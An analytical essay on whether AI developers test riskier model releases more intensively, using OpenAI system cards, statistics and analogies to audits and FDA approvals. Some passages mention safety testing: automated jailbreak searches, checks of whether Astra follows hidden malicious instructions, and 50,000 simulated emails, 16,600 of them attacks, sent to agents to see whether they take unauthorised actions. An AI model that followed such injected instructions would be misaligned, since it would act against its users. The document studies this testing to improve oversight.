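The same six testing times can show how much a few missing figures distort the comparison. Suppose a developer has six low-risk releases and six high-risk ones, and the releases in each group were tested for 3, 5, 8, 10, 14 and 20 days. Both groups average 10 days, so review does not change with risk.

The developer publishes all six low-risk times but leaves out the two high-risk times under a week, which were 3 and 5 days. The other four high-risk releases had 8, 10, 14 and 20 days of testing, an average of 13. Although every published number is accurate, an outsider would conclude that high-risk models get 30% more testing.

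The logarithmic model gives an even larger false rise. The average of ln(days) is about 2.12 for the low-risk releases and 2.50 for the published high-risk ones. The difference, 0.38, is the apparent scaling slope and corresponds to 47% more testing. The false rise is larger because logarithms measure proportional differences, which gives more weight to short testing periods, where the missing releases were.

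The same selective publication can also hide most of a real decline. Suppose the high-risk releases got half as much testing, with 1.5, 2.5, 4, 5, 7 and 10 days. Their true average is 5 days, down from 10, but the developer publishes only the 7 and the 10, which average 8.5. The 50% fall then looks like a 15% fall, small enough to dismiss as chance.

An outsider who doesn't know why the two times are missing can still work out the limits of what they could be. No release can have had less than 0 days. For an upper limit, take 28 days, the time between METR's first access to GPT-5 and that model's release. The four published times add up to 52 days:

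lowest possible average = (52 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 8.7 days

highest possible average = (52 + 28 + 28) / 6 = 18 days

The high-risk average is therefore between 13% below the low-risk average of 10 and 80% above it. The data do not determine whether review rose, fell or stayed flat. A higher upper limit, such as GPT-5.6's 36 days, would only widen the range.

The low-risk releases had 60 days of testing in total, so the high-risk average is higher only if the two missing releases had more than 8 days between them. A single leaked figure might settle whether they did. If a tester revealed that one of them had 9 days, the high-risk average would be above 10 however long the other was tested. If the leaked figure were 3 days, the average could be anywhere from 9.2 to 13.8, and we still wouldn't know which group's average was higher.

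Knowing why figures are missing can help more than finding one of them. If the outsider learned that this developer never publishes times under a week, each of the two missing values could be at most 6 whole days. The high-risk average would then lie between 8.7 and 10.7 days. That range still includes 10 days, but it rules out both the apparent 30% rise and any fall of more than 13%.

The width of the range equals the share of missing releases multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest possible values. Here two of six releases are missing, so the width is one third of 28 days, or 9.3 days. The published releases would have to average more than 15 days for an outsider to be sure that high-risk models got more testing than the low-risk average of 10 days. The real record has far larger gaps. miclchen's index has no exact testing time for any of Google's models, so their range would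 cover nearly everything from 0 to 28 days.

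## Designing a fair comparison across releases

Outsiders are limited to published figures, but they can choose which releases to compare. A good choice separates the effect of risk from the effects of release date and company. That requires comparing a few similar releases and leaving out most of the industry.

### Why pooling companies misleads

Suppose two companies each make four releases, and neither adjusts its review to risk. One spends 40 staff-days on every release and rates three of its four models High. The other spends 10 staff-days on every release and rates one of its four models High. Across both companies, the High releases got 32.5 days on average and the others got 17.5. An outsider who pooled all eight releases would conclude that riskier models get 86% more review, although the gap arises only because the company that reviews every release for longer also rates more of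 its models High.

The regression model avoids this error by giving each company its own starting level, but it still fits one slope for all of them, which assumes that they respond to risk in the same way. If one company doubles its review with each tier and another halves it, the shared slope is zero, which describes neither. It is safer to estimate a slope for each company and then compare the slopes.

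Tiers and documents are also hard to pool across companies, because each company defines its tiers and documents its releases differently. In his newsletter commentary *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's system card a light read by his standards, because it lacks many things that Anthropic's cards include. In a pooled comparison of documentation depth, OpenAI's riskiest model could score below an Anthropic model of middling risk for that reason alone.

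### Comparisons within a company, a tester or a model

The simplest alternative is to compare releases that one developer made within a few weeks but rated at different tiers. The staff, tools and laws are then nearly the same, so the release date explains little of any difference in review. The comparison also needs a control pair of releases at the same tier. OpenAI provided one in August 2026, when it released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI rated both High in biology and cybersecurity, as it had in July, and kept the same safeguards. Any drop in review between July and August therefore can't come from a lower tier. It would show how much review falls because staff already know a model, and an outsider could allow for a drop of that size when comparing other releases.

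An outside tester will probably count its days the same way for each model, so following one tester across several models makes the figures more consistent. Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking ability, scored Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same three sets of challenges, 258 in all. If it published its working time for both models, the two figures would be easy to compare. But a tester's time also depends on how many staff it has free. A developer might also give one tester less time because it has brought in another, so the total across testers matters too. The comparison should include models the tester never received, with a time of zero.

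An outsider could also check whether review becomes more intensive when a model crosses a capability threshold. Ideally, they would compare a model just below the threshold with one just above it, since the two would be almost equally dangerous. This requires a fixed score at which the tier changes, and OpenAI doesn't use one. It has an indicative score for each of its four tests of High biological capability. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each passed two of the tests, and Astra passed three once OpenAI counted refusals as successes. OpenAI treated all three models as High, partly as a precaution.

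Comparing different kinds of risk within one model is more practical. Astra moved up a tier only in cybersecurity. It stayed at High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, so those two areas can serve as controls. In cybersecurity, OpenAI added at least three automated tests, retired three, and had experts supervise long attacks on a browser and an operating system. In biology, it added three tests of Critical capability and began retiring two. In self-improvement, it used the tests it had introduced with GPT-5.6.

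OpenAI used expert-led attacks only in cybersecurity, where Astra's tier rose, which is some evidence that it examined Astra more intensively there. But it also added new tests in biology, where the tier stayed the same. It had been working on those tests before it began testing Astra, so Astra's results can't have prompted them. Some of the new cybersecurity tests may likewise have been routine replacements for tests that had become too easy for models.

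### Astra, Sol and Luna

The best available comparison of tiers within one company comes from a single OpenAI system card covering Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and added Sol and Luna to the card 19 days later. Sol is a cheaper alternative to Astra, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest of the three. The developer, safety framework and style of documentation are the same, and only the cybersecurity tier differs.

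"None reported" in the table means OpenAI doesn't mention such work in the card. The work may still have happened, and a tester may have published it elsewhere.

| | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tier | Critical | High | High |
| Biology tier | High | High | High |
| Tests for High biological capability | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tests for Critical biological capability | 4, plus 2 being retired | 4 | None, because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the High tests |
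| Automated cybersecurity tests | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Expert-supervised hacking | Browser and operating system | None reported | None reported |
| AI self-improvement tests | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Simulated use on past coding tasks | 54,218 tasks | 50,319 tasks | None reported |
| Tests of control over written reasoning | Yes | Yes | Omitted, as in previous cards |
| Automated searches for new jailbreaks | At least 200,000 GPU-hours | None reported | None reported |
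| Outside testing | AISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and four private firms | None reported | None reported |
| Approval of safeguards | Advisory group's recommendation, then leadership's decision | Same | Same |
| Length of text | About 192,000 characters | About 31,500, shared with Luna | Shared with Sol |

Gray Swan, which builds automated attacks on AI systems, tested whether Astra would follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. OpenAI does not name the four private firms. They may include Gray Swan or Irregular, so there could be fewer than nine outside organisations.

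OpenAI gave reasons for only two of the gaps. It skipped Luna's Critical biology tests because of Luna's scores, a reason outsiders can check. It left Luna out of the tests of control over written reasoning, citing its usual practice, which explains much less. It gave no reason for omitting one cybersecurity test and three self-improvement tests for both models.

OpenAI's approval wording for Sol and Luna is nearly the same as for Astra, but it adds that the company's advisory group found the evidence sufficient to recommend rating those two models below Critical in cybersecurity. The Astra wording mentions the group only in connection with the safeguards. Neither version includes how long the group deliberated.

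The text on Astra is about six times as long as the section on Sol and Luna, or about twelve times as long per model. These ratios overstate the difference in documentation, because the section on Sol and Luna refers readers back to the main text for descriptions of the tests.

### Lower risk or reused work?

There is a good case that Sol and Luna got a lighter review because they were less dangerous. On OpenAI's test of recently disclosed software flaws, Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Sol and zero for Luna. On a test of breaking out of restricted software environments, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, and Sol and Luna succeeded on one each. Experts who spent days watching Sol attack a hardened browser would probably have learned little that they couldn't learn from these scores.

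However, a lower tier can call for more testing in one respect. OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical, so missing some further hacking ability could not lower its tier. Sol was rated High, and a missed ability could have left a Critical model with safeguards meant for a High one. OpenAI warns that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. How hard staff tried to bring out Sol's abilities should therefore matter, but the card says much less about this for Sol than for Astra.

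The first evidence for reuse is that OpenAI gave Sol and Luna the same safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Outside testers had already attacked those safeguards, and OpenAI had a full set of new capability tests ready from its work on Astra. OpenAI also reused safeguards for the August versions of GPT-5.6, whose tier had not fallen, so at least the work saved on safeguards doesn't depend on lower risk.

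Biology gives a stronger reason to doubt that the tier explains everything, because all three models were High in biology but OpenAI reports an outside biology test only for Astra. In OpenAI's own tests of high-risk biological requests, without the extra filters that protect the public versions, Astra refused 97.3% of the attacks, Sol 85.8% and Luna 73.8%. An outside tester would have had at least as many weaknesses to find in Sol and Luna, the two cheaper models.

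Lower risk and reuse of earlier work are hard to separate completely as reasons for omitting tests, because OpenAI may know that Sol is less dangerous partly from its work on Astra. If Astra is below High in self-improvement, a weaker model from the same family probably is too, so staff have less reason to run all five tests. Saving money is a less likely motive. One of the omitted tests, PostTrainBench Lite, has 12 tasks that each take up to five hours on a single chip. One attempt at each would take at most 60 chip-hours, far less computing than OpenAI used to search for jailbreaks in Astra.

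However, a cheaper model can still do better on some tests. Sol narrowly beat Astra on two of the four tests for Critical biological capability, although neither model reached a threshold. This also affects the decision on Luna, because the High tests mostly measure laboratory troubleshooting, while the Critical tests measure skills closer to biological design. Luna's low scores on the High tests make high scores on the Critical tests unlikely but do not rule them out.

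### New models and follow-ups

A fourth release helps to separate the effect of the tier from the effect of novelty. On 29 September, OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously and handle recurring work. They use Astra, so they have its Critical rating in cybersecurity. Their section of the card has about 21,000 characters, which is shorter than the section on Sol and Luna. It is also about a ninth as long as the main text on Astra, and the tier can't explain that difference because the rating is the same.

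OpenAI focused its review of dots on what was new about them. In one test, it sent them 50,000 simulated emails, 16,600 of which were attacks, to see whether repeated exposure would lead to an unauthorised action. In another, it changed their permissions halfway through a task. For dangerous capabilities, it relied on its existing tests of Astra.

GPT-5.6 completes a simple four-case comparison. OpenAI called the GPT-5.6 models a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability, but still rated them High.

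| | Flagship with new capabilities | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| High in cybersecurity | GPT-5.6: outside tests by AISI, SecureBio and private firms | GPT-6 Sol and Luna: none reported |
| Critical in cybersecurity | Astra: outside tests by AISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and others | dots: outsiders helped test resistance to hidden instructions |

At both tiers, the flagship got extensive outside testing and the follow-up got little or none. In these four cases, outside testing was more closely associated with novelty than with tier. This is a reasonable use of scarce testers, who are most likely to learn something from a new flagship, but it doesn't quite match companies' claim that they look hardest where the damage could be greatest. Four cases from one company can't establish a general pattern. The table also records only whether outside testing took place, so it wouldn't show a difference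 in working time between GPT-5.6 and Astra.

A minor update to a Critical model would be a better test than dots, because it would have new weights. If OpenAI had outsiders test that update for dangerous capabilities, but not a similar update to a High model, the tier would be the more likely explanation for the difference.

### Other explanations for a change in review

Automation should reduce staff hours on automated tests far more than on manual ones. If hours on manual tests fall just as fast, automation is probably not the main cause of the decline.

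Learning should shorten reviews by testers who already know a developer's systems, but not reviews by newcomers. If newcomers' reviews have become just as short, testers' experience can't be the reason. The developer's own staff could also be learning, but that should help them least with model abilities they haven't tested before.

Competition should shorten reviews when a rival is about to launch, whatever the model's tier. Rivals' launch dates are useful because they change the pressure on a developer without changing how dangerous its model is. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 two days before OpenAI released Astra. The timing could be a sign of a race or a coincidence, and such coincidences are common. Anthropic had four launches between 9 June and 1 September, so roughly one day in four was within two days of an Anthropic launch. A pattern over many releases would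 be more convincing, especially if companies published their originally planned launch dates so outsiders could see which ones moved.

Government requests can make a review look longer without adding examination. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June, after "multiple weeks" of attacking and strengthening the safeguards. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (2026) reports that the preview went to a small number of companies as part of continuing talks with the US government. General release followed on 9 July.

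Private firms had 36 days to attack GPT-5.6's safeguards before its general release but only 23 before its preview, so counting to general release makes the same review look 57% longer. OpenAI said it would continue testing during the preview, so some of the extra 13 days were real review, but some may have been spent waiting for the government. Since governments take most interest in the most capable models, such waits would make review time appear to rise with risk even if the developer had no policy of reviewing riskier models more intensively.

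### What a small sample can show

All of these influences can act on the same release, and there are too few releases to estimate each one. Even the simplest test, which ignores them all, needs a strong pattern. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, in this case releases ordered by risk level and by review intensity. With *n* releases and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

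where *d* is the difference between a release's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orderings match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Researchers usually call a result significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as strong, in either direction, no more than 5% of the time. With ten releases, the correlation has to reach about 0.65. With six, it has to reach about 0.89, which means the two rankings can differ by at most two separate swaps of neighbouring releases. With four, which is all that METR's testing times for OpenAI's models cover, even a perfect match isn't enough. Two of the 24 possible orders are a perfect match or a perfect reversal, so chance would produce one of them 8.3% of the time.

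A weak result from a small sample doesn't show that developers review riskier releases no more intensively than others. If the true correlation between risk and review intensity were 0.5, a study of ten releases would fail to detect it about 70% of the time. An outsider would need about 30 releases for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Tiers make the comparison harder because many releases share the same one. If one release out of ten is Critical, the strongest possible evidence is that it got the most review, which would happen by chance 10% of the time. With two Critical releases out of ten, the chance that both would get more review than all the others is 1 in 45, or about 2%. However, dots can't count as a second Critical model because it runs on the same model as Astra.

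OpenAI made at least ten releases between April and September 2026, counting each model, the August updates and dots. At that rate, reaching 30 would take about 18 months. By then the company may have replaced the safety framework that defines its tiers. Several of the releases would also share a model or a set of tests, so they would provide less evidence than 30 independent ones.

Trying many comparisons on a small sample also risks a false positive. Suppose an outsider compares four measures of review with both the advance risk rating and the final tier, which makes eight tests. If there is no relationship and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The outsider should therefore choose the main comparison before looking at the data, and also report the others.

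### How researchers measured audits

A similar question arises in financial auditing, because an accounting firm can lose a lawsuit if it approves a risky client's accounts after too little work. Bell, Landsman and Shackelford (2001), in *Auditors' Perceived Business Risk and Audit Fees*, used a large international accounting firm's confidential survey data on 422 audits. They found that high risk increased the hours auditors worked but not the fee per hour, though they had expected it to increase both.

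An AI developer's total spending on a risky model could likewise rise because staff do more work or because the same work costs more. Bell and colleagues could separate these causes because they had data on hours as well as fees. For AI models, outsiders sometimes learn the cost of a safeguard or a delay, but almost never the hours worked.

*Audit labor usage and fees under business risk auditing* examines 165 audits from 2002, after an auditor had changed its method to focus more on the risks of each client's business. Riskier clients got more labour from staff at every rank. Compared with the old method, senior staff did a larger share of the work, and total labour was only modestly lower. The researchers could separate the effect of the method from the effect of risk because they had earlier benchmarks for the same auditor. A similar study of an AI company would need staff hours by seniority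 from before and after the company automated its tests.

The auditors assigned the risk ratings in these studies, so the ratings could have the same circularity as developers' tiers. An auditor who worked longer might have found more reasons to call a client risky. It would help to know whether the firm set the rating before the work began.

### How researchers studied drug approvals

Researchers have studied how time pressure affects drug approvals. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies in exchange for committing to review deadlines, and it promised to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs the agency approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs.

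KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter corrected the study after the FDA found mistakes in it. In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. A severe problem meant withdrawal from the market or a "black box" warning, the label for a drug's most serious dangers. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records were missing many too.

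The correction shows that a few cases can change such results substantially, even with 314 drugs. The revised percentages correspond to only about 13 problem drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Four or five more problem drugs among those approved at other times were enough to reduce the ratio between the groups from nearly 5:1 to 3:1.

The association also doesn't prove that haste caused the problems. Difficult applications may take longer to review, and so reach the deadline more often, but may also turn out worse for reasons unrelated to haste. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, insisted the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. Carpenter saw the deadlines as stand-ins for pressure to approve.

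A follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), addressed the timing more directly and found that decisions piled up just before the deadlines, so the deadlines changed when reviewers decided. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputed the analysis that linked those decisions to later safety problems. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written to the journal about the 2008 study. Both sides could argue in this detail because they had a list of approved drugs, their dates and what happened to them.

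*Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* uses the FDA's public databases to measure review time from the day a company submitted a drug to the day the agency approved it. An AI model's release date is comparable to the approval date, but there is no public record of when its review began. AI models also have no standard penalty, like a black box warning, to show that a model turned out to be more dangerous than its reviewers thought.

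Problems after release are an imperfect measure even in medicine. *How safe are new drugs?* found no change in the share of drugs withdrawn in Canada across four five-year periods, although reports of side effects rose by 799% from 1998 to 2011 and prescriptions by only 107%. The paper suggests that review before approval may have become less strict. The opposite is also possible. If officials had become better at detecting dangerous drugs but withdrew no more of them, fewer dangerous drugs may have reached the market. The paper concludes that telling competing explanations apart would require internal documents from the regulator.

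The same ambiguity would affect a count of jailbreaks found after an AI release. More people search for flaws in a popular model, so it could have more known jailbreaks than an obscure model that got a worse pre-release review. An outsider would need to know how many people searched, or give the same testers the same amount of time with each model.

### A minimum set of fields

A fair test of whether riskier models get more intensive review would be possible if developers published the following for every release:

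1. The model and configuration, with the dates when staff in general, the first outside customers and the public could use it.
2. The last fully reviewed model it builds on, and the tests and safeguards carried over from it.
3. The risk level expected before the review, the final tier in each area, and the dates of both ratings.
4. The date of the first checkpoint that staff could test, and the dates when the review began and ended.
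5. Staff hours spent on examination, with automated tests, manual tests and repairs counted separately.
6. Total computing used for testing, including the models that carry out attacks.
7. For each outside tester, the access window, working time in person-days and depth of access, and whether it reached a conclusion. If nobody outside tested the model, the entry should be zero.
8. Any standard test that staff left out, and the reason.
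9. Who approved the release and when, the launch date originally planned, and how often the approvers asked for more evidence.
10. The number of serious problems found before release and in the first 90 days after it, using one definition for all releases.

Few of these fields would help an attacker, since none requires a developer to describe a jailbreak or a dangerous result. Rivals might learn something from the dates, but a developer could publish them three months after launch. Staff hours are probably the hardest field to fill in, but even rough estimates would be useful if the developer used the same method for every release.
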